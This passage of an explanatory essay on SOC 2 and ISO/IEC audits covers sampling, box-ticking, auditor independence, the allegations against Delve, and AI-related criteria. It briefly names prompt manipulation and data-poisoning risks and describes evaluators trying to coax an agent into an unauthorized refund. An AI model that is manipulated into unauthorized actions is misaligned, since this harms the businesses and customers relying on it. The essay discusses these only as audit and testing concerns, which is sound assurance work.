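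Even so, the Act does not put a number on acceptable risk. It requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment first. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside auditor. This arrangement is the reverse of ISO certification, because the law specifies whose safety counts but in most cases lets a company declare its own compliance.

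### What flexibility buys and what it costs

The AICPA wrote the Trust Services Criteria for use with many kinds of organization, including organizations of different sizes. One criterion requires a board of directors that is independent of management and oversees the company's controls. A bank has such a board, but the board of a six-person start-up may be two founders and an investor. A rule requiring an audit committee would either exclude the start-up or lead it to create one in name only. According to Baker Tilly, smaller, less complex organizations may meet these objectives with a simpler structure under the AICPA's guide.

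Technology also changes faster than standards do. For years, security experts told companies to make everyone change passwords every few months. In 2017, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised against it, since people who must keep inventing passwords tend to choose weak ones. A company with a SOC 2 report could rewrite its control the same week, while a fixed checklist would have made it keep the counterproductive rule until the checklist was revised. AI safeguards go out of date much faster than password rules, and a detailed 2024 rule for filtering a chatbot's answers would be of little use for an agent that can move money.

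The work of comparing companies falls mainly on the people who read the reports. A law firm choosing between Pellworth and a competitor cannot rank them by their SOC 2 opinions, which may be word for word the same. It has to find the control on departing staff in each report and compare one hour with ten days, then do the same for backups, software updates and everything else it cares about. A dentist's office does not have the staff for this, though a large bank may.

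Careful suppliers lose out as well. If customers cannot tell the strong control from the weak one, Pellworth gets nothing for paying for the strong one, and a cheaper competitor can undercut it. Some customers do read reports closely, which reduces the pressure to choose weaker controls but does not remove it.

A scheme could keep much of the flexibility and still make reports comparable by requiring every organization to disclose the same few figures, such as the longest time a former employee's account may stay open, while letting each organization set its own values. A standard could also set a minimum for the few controls on which experts agree and let organizations decide the rest. But companies will focus on improving the figures they must publish, and a minimum can easily become the norm.

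### Firmer criteria for AI

In October 2026, the AICPA published a draft revision of the Trust Services Criteria, which is open for comment until January 15, 2027. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove some, and add requirements in areas that need more attention. If the AICPA approves it, the new version will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier. The current criteria are meant for several kinds of engagement, which partly explains their vague reference to "objectives". In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG expects the revised criteria to be specific to SOC 2 and SOC 3.

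The draft addresses AI through new points of focus. As Umesh lists them, they cover:

- AI governance and the monitoring of models;
- prompt manipulation, in which someone words an input so as to make a model misbehave;
- data poisoning, meaning the corruption of the data a model learns from;
- the management of training data;
- the disclosure of AI-generated outputs;
- risks from automated decisions.

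This is a sensible list, and it will prompt auditors to ask about things many of them now overlook. But if points of focus stay optional, a company can get a favorable opinion without addressing each one. The draft also appears to let companies choose their own commitments, so an auditor would have little to test if a company promised nothing about how its model behaves.

A second proposal could do more to help readers compare reports. The AICPA also sought comments in November 2026 on new criteria for the system description, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). Companies disclose their principal commitments in that description, so it would be the natural place to require specific figures in a common format. People who read SOC 2 reports professionally could usefully ask for that requirement.

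The AICPA also teamed up with a company that writes its own AI controls, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The start-up emerged in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. According to Fortune (2025), it aims to build the insurance, audit and certification infrastructure for AI agents, AI systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or editing files. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes the standard as positioned to be a "SOC 2 for AI agents" and notes that it covers risks outside existing certifications, such as agents that take unauthorized actions.

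AIUC-1 is firmer than SOC 2 because AIUC writes the controls, which leaves the client less room to choose easy ones, and because certification includes testing the agent itself. A technical evaluator can try to talk a customer-service agent into giving an unauthorized refund, whereas a management-system auditor might confirm that the company has a procedure for preventing such refunds. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, gathers the audit evidence, while AIUC runs the technical evaluations, repeats them every quarter and issues the certificate.

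Some of the work overlaps for companies that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Sensiba, another audit firm that AIUC has provisionally accredited, says the two standards share controls, particularly in governance and data security, and that it is practical for many companies to pursue both at once.

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). "Business risk" is a fair description, because a company that buys an agent wants to know whether it will leak customer records or embarrass the company in public, and AIUC-1 seems well suited to assessing that. A review with this focus is less useful for judging whether a model could help someone build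 a weapon.

The partnership also bears on who should write the criteria. AIUC developed AIUC-1 with the Cloud Security Alliance, the nonprofit research organization MITRE and the law firm Orrick, and a consortium of corporate security leaders supports it. But AIUC owns the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. The insurance may help, because an insurer that pays when a certified agent fails has a reason to keep the criteria demanding. Yet AIUC also needs many companies to get certified, and a standard that most applicants fail would not sell. An accountant giving a formal opinion against AIUC-1 would want to know whether it was developed through due process and, if it was not, would have to apply the four tests to the standard directly.

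## Testing the controls and reporting the result

Once the controls are documented, the auditor has to find out whether each one would work if people followed it, and whether people did follow it. Accountants call these design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. Evidence of operating effectiveness usually comes from a sample, and readers often take it to prove more than it does.

### Design and operation

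The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed American companies, defines effective design and effective operation in *AS 2201* (2007). The standard governs financial audits and not SOC 2, but SOC 2 auditors work with the same ideas. A control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective when people with the right authority and competence operate it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if it works as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence.

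Under Pellworth's strong control, the personnel system closes a leaver's account within an hour. The accountant can test the design by following one departure from beginning to end, which auditors call a walkthrough. A clerk enters the leaving date, the personnel system sends a message, and the contract database closes the account. The accountant also asks about cases the control might miss, such as a contractor leaving. If contractors have logins but no entry in the personnel system, nothing triggers the closure. This is a design failure, because the contractor can still read the contracts even when everyone follows the procedure. If the clerk forgets to enter a leaving date for two weeks, the failure is in the control's operation.

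A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls and checks that the company has put them in place, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation. The auditor Pierce (2026) writes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that most large companies and nearly all financial institutions want a Type 2, though many will accept a Type 1 from a new supplier that has a Type 2 on the way. His firm recommends that a Type 2 cover at least six months, because one that covers three may be worth little more than a Type 1. A quarterly review happens only once in three months, so the accountant has a single case to examine.

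### Four kinds of test

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they would look like this at Pellworth:

| Test | What the accountant does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the IT manager how Pellworth closes accounts | The manager may describe the policy and not the practice |
| Observation | Watches the system close one account | People take more care in front of an auditor, and other days may differ |
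| Inspection | Compares leaving times in the personnel system with closing times in the database log | The records may be incomplete or wrong |
| Reperformance | Repeats the nightly comparison of open accounts with the payroll, and checks that Pellworth's own run flagged the same accounts | The accountant repeats it for only a few nights |

Under the PCAOB standard, inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. It is still useful because it uncovers things that nobody wrote down. The choice of test also depends on what evidence the control leaves. An auditor can inspect a database log, but management's attitude to security may leave no document, in which case the auditor has to ask questions and observe.

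Reperformance takes the most work, so auditors tend to save it for the controls that matter most. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors must gather more evidence as the risk attached to a control rises, and they should vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. If Pellworth knew that its accountant always looked at March, it could follow its controls carefully that month and neglect them the rest of the year.

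One test may be enough for an automated control, because software does the same thing every time until somebody changes it. But a single test can miss a change. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) gives the example of rules that protect a company's code from unapproved edits. An auditor can confirm that the rules are on today, but an administrator could have turned them off in April and on again in May. A more thorough auditor also checks whether the company would have noticed. KPMG also warns about a "test of one" for controls that depend on people. Inspecting a single security alert shows that the monitoring tool produces alerts, but not that staff dealt with them all year.

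### What a sample can show

When a control operates hundreds of times, the accountant asks for a list of every case in the period and tests a sample. If the control fails in a share *p* of cases, a randomly chosen case is fine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* cases drawn at random from a large population are all fine with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. So the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

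| Cases sampled | Control fails 1% of the time | 5% of the time | 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| 25 | 22% | 72% | 93% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% | 99% |
| 59 | 45% | 95% | over 99% |

If a control fails 5% of the time, an accountant who tests 25 cases has a 28% chance of finding no failures. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the accountant would need to test 59 cases. For a control that fails 1% of the time, the accountant would need to test 299 cases.

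SOC 2 sets no fixed sample size. Accounting firms use their own tables, based mostly on how often a control operates. Common figures are one case for a yearly control, two for a quarterly one, two to five for a monthly one, and 25 to 60 for one that operates many times a day. Pierce uses 25 in his worked example. If a sample of 25 shows no exceptions, the auditor can say with 90% confidence that the control fails less than about 9% of the time, though a customer who reads "no exceptions noted" probably assumes a lower failure rate.

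The formula slightly understates the chance of finding a failure in a small population. Sixty people left Pellworth last year. If three of their accounts (5%) stayed open too long, a sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 81% of the time, compared with 72% for the same failure rate in a very large population. If only one account stayed open too long, the chance would be 42%.

That estimate is far too optimistic if the list is incomplete. Pierce finds more exceptions under CC6.2, the criterion on granting and removing logins, than under any other. The account left open usually belonged to a contractor or was in a forgotten secondary system, such as a marketing tool. If the accountant draws the sample from a personnel list that leaves out contractors, no sample, however large, will find a contractor's open account. A good accountant therefore tests the list first, for example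 by checking that names from contractors' invoices appear on it. An auditor might reasonably prefer 25 cases from a complete list to 59 from a doubtful one.

### The ISO cycle

ISO certifiers also interview people, watch processes and read records, but they spread the work over three years. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, sets this three-year cycle. The Philippine accreditation body (PAB) assesses certifiers using its *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), which restates the standard's requirements as questions.

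In stage 1, the certifier reads the organization's documents, talks to staff and judges whether the organization is ready for the main audit. It warns the organization about anything that could become a nonconformity, which is a finding that a requirement is not met. In stage 2, auditors go to the organization's sites and check whether the management system works in practice. Someone other than the auditors then decides whether to grant the certificate.

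Surveillance audits follow at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of that decision. The auditors must look at certain things every time, including internal audits, complaints and the previous audit's nonconformities, but they need not review the whole system. A recertification audit covers the whole system in the third year, before the certificate expires.

The time an auditor gets depends mainly on headcount. For ISO 9001, the quality standard, the starting figures are in the IAF's *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety* (2023). The IAF, or International Accreditation Forum, is an association of accreditation bodies. An organization with 100 people would start from these figures:

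| Audit | Share of initial audit time | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 and 2 together | All | 7 |
| Each year's surveillance | About a third | About 2.5 |
| Recertification | About two-thirds | About 4.5 |

The certifier then adds time for factors such as risky products or complicated processes, and subtracts up to 30% for factors such as a mature system. These reductions could shorten the initial audit of our 100-person organization to about five days.

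Audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. An organization with 10,000 people starts from 22 days, about three times as many as one with 100. That is roughly one minute of auditing per employee, compared with 34 minutes at the smaller organization. This slower growth is partly justified, because thousands of people at a large company may use the same purchasing procedure. But auditors necessarily leave much more of a large organization unexamined.

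Certifiers may also count fewer people than the organization employs. In *Question 37.11 Audit time determination*, European Accreditation (the association of Europe's accreditation bodies) describes a certifier that counted a client's 240 staff as 98, on the grounds that 140 factory workers did repetitive work. Under the IAF's table, that shortens the initial audit from nine days to seven.

ISO/IEC 27001 audits come under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27006-1, whose mandatory annex on audit time also takes headcount into account. According to European Accreditation's *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*, the certifier may count people who perform an identical activity as the square root of their number, so 49 technicians can count as seven. The certifier must first consider the risk of the work. This is important in security because an attacker only has to fool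 one technician, even if all 49 follow the same procedure.

### What a perfect result leaves open

Even if the accountant tested every case and found no failures, the result would show only that the control ran, not that it would stop an attacker. The standard for ISO/IEC 27001 certifiers, ISO (2024), acknowledges in a note to its definition of a control that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

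Attackers can search for the one failure that an auditor's random sample misses. Suppose Pellworth has 1,000 servers and has installed a critical security update on all but one. A random sample of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including the unpatched server, but an attacker can scan all 1,000. By ordinary audit standards, a control that works 99.9% of the time is excellent, yet the Equifax breach began with one portal that employees had failed to patch.

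An attacker can also bypass a control. Pellworth may close all sixty leavers' accounts within the hour while a stranger persuades the call center to reset a current employee's password. Tests of the account closures would be accurate but wouldn't reveal this weakness. A penetration test, in which security specialists try to break in, would help to find it. SOC 2 auditors commonly look for evidence that the company commissioned such tests and dealt with the findings, but they do not normally carry them out.

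Finally, the test results cover only the past. The report template in Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report for XYZ Company* includes the usual warning that the auditor's conclusions apply only to the stated period, since changes in technology or business may make a good control inadequate. This matters more for a company that rebuilds its product every month than for one whose operations rarely change.

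### Box-ticking

In an audit, evidence that is easy to produce can displace evidence that matters. The term "box-ticking" is more useful as a name for this process than as an insult, which is how people who dislike audits usually use it.

A company can end up designing its controls around the audit without anyone being dishonest. An auditor needs evidence that can go in a file for a colleague to check later, and a dated approval is ideal. The company learns which records the auditor asks for and writes its controls to generate them. Staff then spend their limited time on the controls that somebody will check.

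In a quarterly review of who has access to Pellworth's contracts, a manager might receive a list of 400 accounts, scroll to the bottom and click "approve all". This takes two minutes and leaves a perfect record. An engineer might spend an afternoon working out why an old program can still read every contract, then remove its access, without leaving any record that the auditor will request. If Pellworth is short of staff before the audit, it will cut work like hers rather than the review.

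Compliance software can speed up testing by connecting to a company's systems and collecting evidence automatically. But as KPMG points out, a tool may confirm that encryption is on for every database it monitors without establishing that it monitors every relevant one. In the worst cases, the auditor adds little to what the tool collected. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) warns of engagements that use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, which does not meet professional standards.

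To detect box-ticking, an auditor can ask whether the record would look any different if the control had failed. A manager's approval of an access review looks the same whether or not she read the list. The auditor could check how many accounts the last four reviews removed, or pick ten people who have changed jobs and see whether the review caught their old permissions. Both tests take longer than confirming that an approval exists, but they give much better evidence of whether the review works.

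Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, is the best-known critic of this kind of auditing. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described modern auditing as the "control of control". As organizations became too big and complicated to check directly, auditors increasingly examined the systems by which organizations checked themselves. Organizations responded by making themselves easy to audit, which did not necessarily make them work well. Power described two ways this could go wrong. In what he called decoupling, a compliance department produces paperwork for the auditors while everybody else carries on as before. In colonization, the audit changes the work itself, and people come to value whatever leaves a record.

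ISO/IEC 27001 fits his description closely. At Pellworth, a nightly check would control access to the contracts, and an internal auditor would review that check. A certifier would then review the internal audit, and an accreditation body would review the certifier, so each reviewer would be further from the contracts than the one before.

There is a good reply to Power, though. Nobody can personally check every login at a company with 10,000 employees, and a sound system also protects accounts created after an inspection. Auditors also check real accounts, as when an accountant compares 25 leaving dates with 25 log entries. And the routine can be worth having even if the company set it up for the auditor. Pierce hears from clients in their second year that access reviews they introduced for SOC 2 caught problems they would otherwise have missed. He sells audits, so this is weak evidence,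 but it is plausible that a manager who has to open the access list four times a year will sometimes read it and notice a problem.

Power's argument is strongest against audits in which nobody examines the thing that needs protecting. Audit designers can guard against this by requiring direct tests of the most important controls, however good the management system looks.

### Opinions and exceptions

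An accountant who has finished testing for a Type 2 report gives an opinion on the company's description and on the design and operation of its controls. Under the AICPA's rules, the accountant seeks "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute, and expresses the opinion "in all material respects", according to *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*. Small failures therefore need not change it. There are four kinds of opinion:

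| Opinion | Meaning | How Pellworth might get one |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified (also "unmodified" or "clean") | The company met the criteria in all material respects | A few accounts stayed open a day too long |
| Qualified | The company met the criteria except in a specific area | Pellworth failed to remove leavers' access for much of the year, but other controls worked |
| Adverse | The company did not meet the criteria | Failures in access, monitoring and software changes were serious and widespread |
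| Disclaimer | The accountant could not get enough evidence to give an opinion | Pellworth lost its logs for most of the period |

Most reports have a clean opinion, and many of those still list exceptions. In a made-up example from Pierce, a company promises to remove a leaver's access within one business day. The accountant samples 25 leavers and finds that two kept their access for 9 and 16 days.

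The accountant has to judge whether this affects the opinion. The opinion might stay clean if the logs show that neither person used the account, and if nobody could log in without a company laptop, which both had returned. A clean opinion would be much harder to justify if one of them had been a database administrator who logged in on day 12. The accountant is deciding whether the company still met the criterion, which is possible with one imperfect control if others make up for it.

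The reader may need to judge more strictly. Two failures in 25 is 8%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. At the upper end, about a quarter of the people who leave could still get in. Management can respond to exceptions in an optional last section of the report, often by promising to fix them. The accountant gives no opinion on that section, so the promise remains untested until at least the next report.

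### Nonconformities and the ISO certificate

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors grade a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can add up to a major one if they point to a systemic failure. Missing one signature on a quarterly review would probably be a minor nonconformity for Pellworth, while never having carried out an internal audit would be a major one.

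Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the organization has effectively corrected any major nonconformity. If it can't verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only has to accept the organization's plan for correcting it, so a newly certified organization may still have known problems that it has promised to fix.

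Auditors must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement and the evidence for it. They may not suggest a solution, since that would bring them close to auditing their own advice. The PAB checklist also covers whether auditors avoid recording nonconformities as "opportunities for improvement". That label would be convenient for both the auditors and the organization, because the organization can ignore an opportunity for improvement.

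Outside readers see almost none of this. The certificate, often a single page, gives the organization's name and location, the standard and its edition, the scope, the relevant dates, an identification code and the certifier's name. It need not include how many days the auditors spent, what they sampled or what they found. Those details are in an audit report that goes to the organization, and the certifier must generally keep them confidential. On request, the certifier should confirm whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. To learn more, a customer has to ask the organization for the audit report, including any open nonconformities. A refusal doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but a customer with enough bargaining power should insist on seeing the report.

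### How to read a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report usually runs to 50 to 150 pages, and few customers have time to read all of them. This order gets to the important parts first:

1. **Find the accountant's opinion.** It should be in Section I, with the signature of a licensed accounting firm. Pierce once opened a supplier's "SOC 2" that had a management assertion, a system description and a list of controls but no opinion. The supplier had written the whole thing itself.
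2. **See which kind of opinion it is.** If it is anything but clean, read the accountant's explanation before going further.
3. **Check that the report covers what you are buying.** Compare the system, categories and dates with the service you will use, and note any subcontractors whose controls the accountant did not test.
4. **Read the company's commitments in Section III.** A clean opinion on a weak promise is worth little.
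5. **Choose the five or so controls whose failure would hurt you most, and read their tests in Section IV.** Look for inspection or reperformance. If the accountant only asked questions, or looked at one case of something that people do every day, ask the supplier why.
6. **Look for controls that nobody could test.** If the company had no security incidents during the period, the accountant may have had no incident response to examine. The report should disclose this, but it is easy to mistake for a pass.
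7. **Read every exception.** Work out the failure rate, then ask how long each failure lasted, whether anybody took advantage of it, and what else would have stopped them. Compare last year's report to see whether the same control failed then.
8. **List the controls that the supplier expects you to operate.** Give each one to a named person at your own organization.
9. **Send the supplier your remaining questions before you sign the contract.** You will have much less leverage afterwards.

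## Paying and supervising the auditor

Even a careful reader of a SOC 2 report has to trust that the auditor did the tests and reported the failures. In both SOC 2 and ISO audits, the organization being audited chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year.

### Who hires the auditor

Suppose Pellworth pays its accountant $30,000 a year. The law firms that rely on the report pay nothing and have no say in who writes it. If the accountant qualifies the opinion because former employees kept their access for weeks, Pellworth may lose a customer and may switch accountants. If the accountant does not qualify the opinion, probably nothing happens, because most forgotten accounts never lead to a breach and few customers could trace a breach back to a poor audit.

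Some clients do want a thorough audit. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about their customers' data would prefer to have no findings but use any they get to improve. A start-up that needs a report quickly to close a sale has much less use for findings, and it can shop around for an accountant who is unlikely to report any.

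A lax auditor may not lose business, because outsiders see too little of its work for it to get a bad reputation. SOC 2 reports have a restricted readership, so few people ever see two from the same audit firm, and an ISO certificate contains almost no information about the audit behind it.

### Independence, peer review and licensing

The AICPA requires a SOC 2 accountant to be independent of the client. The accountant may not own shares in the client, make management's decisions or charge a fee that depends on the opinion. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the client can still choose, pay and replace the accountant.

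The second safeguard is peer review, in which another accounting firm inspects the auditor's practice, normally every three years. According to the AICPA, the reviewer first learns about the auditor's clients and quality-control policies and assesses where the risks are. The reviewer then reads a selection of files, which must include at least one SOC 2 or similar engagement if the auditor does such work. The result is a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail.

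The same incentive problem arises here, because the firm under review pays its reviewer and also chooses it (the AICPA's 2025 question-and-answer guide has a section on choosing). A reviewer who fails many firms can expect to be hired less often. To counter this, a committee has to accept each review, and the AICPA has specialists recheck some reviewers' work.

A firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrolls, so a high-volume firm could sign hundreds of reports before anybody inspects one. A reviewer who reads a single file can also easily miss copying, because a copied report looks normal until you compare it with another.

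State boards of accountancy have the strongest sanction because they can suspend or revoke an accountant's license. NASBA, the boards' national association, describes in *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies* how a federal case against an accountant, such as one brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, can provide the basis for a state case. Federal agencies seldom look into SOC 2 reports on private companies, so for these the boards have to rely on complaints and their own investigators. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Blake Oliver finds it unclear who, if anyone, is checking these reports.

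### Accreditation of ISO certifiers

The standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1, identifies the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality. The standard permits the fee but bars a certifier from certifying a management system it recently helped build. If a consultant advertises that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular certifier, that certifier must act to correct the claim.

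Accreditation bodies check whether certifiers follow these rules. They inspect a certifier's offices and files and send assessors to watch some of its audits. A certifier that performs badly can lose its accreditation.

Accreditation is closer supervision than peer review, because the overseer is a standing body rather than a competitor. But certifiers pay the accreditation bodies too. Each European Union country has a single national accreditation body, which limits shopping around, whereas several compete in the United States. Auditors also tend to behave better when an assessor is present. And since accreditation is optional, a certifier that loses it can keep issuing certificates to customers who don't check.

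### Compliance platforms

A compliance software vendor now often stands between the client and the auditor. Dozens of vendors sell this software, which can draft policies, track controls and collect evidence. The accountants who spoke to the Journal of Accountancy accept that these tools are useful.

Most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign a SOC 2 opinion, so some refer their customers to a network of accounting firms, often small ones and sometimes with overseas operations. An accountant with 200 clients from one vendor has more reason to please the vendor than any single client, because the practice could not survive without the vendor's referrals, though it could easily lose one client.

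In February 2026, members of the SOC 2 Working Group warned in the Journal of Accountancy about vendors that promise "fast and easy" reports within weeks or even hours. They feared that accountants would cut corners to compete. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described template reports, any five of which are the same except for the client's logo. These accountants compete with the cheap firms and would like to charge more, so their warning is partly self-interested. But anyone who can get five of the reports can easily check O'Brien's claim.

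Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, published that April, set out arrangements with platforms that can threaten an accountant's independence or breach other professional rules:

- The platform supplies a large share of the accountant's clients.
- It sells a package that includes the examination, and sets the fee.
- It imposes a deadline without regard to how much work the examination needs.
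- It charges the accountant for access to evidence.
- It forbids the accountant to "disparage" it, which could keep the accountant from telling the client about a problem.
- It advertises a "100% pass rate".

An accountant who finds a significant threat of this kind must apply a safeguard or turn down the work. This leaves the decision to the person who would lose the income. The rule on advertising is firmer, because accountants are responsible when a vendor promotes their services misleadingly.

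Some companies offer the software and the audit under one brand. Thoropass, for instance, has an audit arm, Thoropass Assurance, and announced that the arm had passed peer review. When a platform belongs to the auditor's network, the auditor has to consider the platform's interests in judging independence.

### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 to sell fast, AI-driven compliance. It raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million. In late December, hundreds of its clients received an anonymous email saying that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been publicly accessible and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik, the chief executive, told clients that human error had exposed a document containing links to "draft audit reports", but denied the email's other claims.

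A group of clients then compared notes and, in March 2026, published their findings anonymously in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). They accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions itself.

Part of their article describes one client's experience with Delve. Delve first quoted $15,000, then dropped the price to $6,000 during negotiations, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included. Its platform offered ready-made board minutes, ten standard risks and three invented security incidents for a practice exercise, all of which the client could accept with a click. A public page listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work. Delve also told the client that it had never failed an audit.

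The account is anonymous and comes from an angry customer, but it is believable partly because its authors admit their own misconduct. They had no time to rewrite the policies, so they adopted them knowing they were false, and later gave their own customers false answers based on them. Many of those customers never looked at the report. Others asked for documents such as the penetration test, which did not exist, and some of those deals fell through.

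The leaked files are stronger evidence, because anyone who has them can repeat the analysis. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms among them. A sentence about software that scans devices automatically appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. Corporate Compliance Insights wrote that 493 reports were "nearly identical", but a search for single sentences can't establish that. Shared wording in a system description could also be innocent, since many start-ups use the same cloud services and templates.

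The test results are much harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports had the same tests and conclusions. In every one, the auditor had supposedly been unable to test four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. No company had suffered a security incident, made a significant change to key staff or lost a customer. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 600,000.

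The fourth control was having cyber insurance. The stated conclusion was that nobody could test this control because no cyber incidents had occurred, but an accountant can test it by asking to see the policy.

Some of the drafts already contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results, although the client had not yet supplied a signature or a description of its business. The allegation that Delve wrote conclusions before evidence arrived is based on these drafts. They show only that the conclusions came before the description, since a client could already have uploaded other evidence to the platform. But an accountant cannot properly give an opinion on a description that does not exist.

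DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients over the previous six months went to one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. If Delve did supply its clients' auditors this way, it created the kind of concentration the Journal of Accountancy warned about. DeepDelver describes the auditors as Indian "certification mills" working through American shell companies, and says every draft had Accorp's license number already filled in. The allegation that the firms signed whatever Delve gave them remains unproven.

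Delve denied wrongdoing. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quotes Kaushik dismissing the posts as "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". The company said that independent, licensed auditors issue all final reports, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, reports in *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* that the founders also accused a "malicious actor" of buying Delve's service under false pretenses and taking its data.

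Delve's best argument is that the leaked files were drafts. An auditor could have replaced every placeholder before signing. Comparing the signed reports with the drafts would do much to settle this, as would the auditors' working papers, which should record who tested what and when.

In April, Kaushik conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by Observatorio Global UDLAP. Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered clients free re-audits. So Delve has accepted that some of the auditing was poor, but not that it wrote the auditors' conclusions.

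### What courts and supervisors have done

The market reacted first. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator cut ties with Delve in early April, and clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced they were moving to rival platforms.

The lawsuits arose from a separate event on March 27, 2026, when attackers put malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used piece of open-source software, online for about 40 minutes. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, was among the victims. LiteLLM's maker had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve, although Mercor was not a Delve client. According to ComplianceHub, the plaintiffs in *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, a proposed class action in a federal court in Texas, named Delve as a defendant and alleged that it had fabricated at least 494 reports.

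Even if the plaintiffs prove that the audits were a sham, they may struggle to show that honest audits would have prevented the theft. The attackers stole the credentials used to publish LiteLLM. A good auditor might have noticed that those credentials were poorly protected, or might have tested 25 other items and not examined the credentials at all.

WeMoral also reports that a class action against Delve was filed in Northern California on April 21. *Mercor Data Breach*, by the law firm Hausfeld, describes a suit the firm filed there that day as a case about the Mercor breach.

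As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the allegations against Delve, and no regulator or state licensing board has publicly announced action against Delve or the audit firms. Boards often investigate in confidence, so an investigation may be under way.

The AICPA has so far responded with guidance for the whole profession. It had anticipated part of the problem. AICPA's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* refers to a December 2022 alert about auditors who rely on SOC 2 tools without testing whether the information in them is complete and accurate. In April, AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) gave accountants further advice on their arrangements with platforms.

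AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) carried an article in May that treats the hours spent on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor. The Journal of Accountancy reports that reviewers now have instructions to look harder when timelines seem unreasonable, often by comparing about five SOC 2 engagements from different partners. If the risk assessments and tests are identical, the firm will probably have to fix its procedures or pay an outsider to review its finished work. From June 1, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early on.

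These are good changes, and comparing five reports would probably have exposed copying on the scale that DeepDelver alleges. But another plan could weaken enforcement. The AICPA's *Proposal to revise process for ethics enforcement and peer review* (2026) would send complaints about SOC 2 work and similar engagements to the firm's current or next peer review, instead of having the AICPA's ethics division investigate. The AICPA expects this to fix problems faster, but the next review could be years away, and its main purpose is to improve the firm's work rather than to punish misconduct.

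In August, the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Public Session Meeting Agenda* (2026) listed a poll on expanding peer review to international firms.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Delve is a single disputed case, and nobody knows how many other SOC 2 reports have the same faults. Better evidence on what happens when clients choose and pay their auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where some industrial plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

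The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once over two years:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. They had independent technical staff return to a random sample of plants and repeat the auditor's measurements, which they called back-checks.
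4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that agreed with the back-checks.

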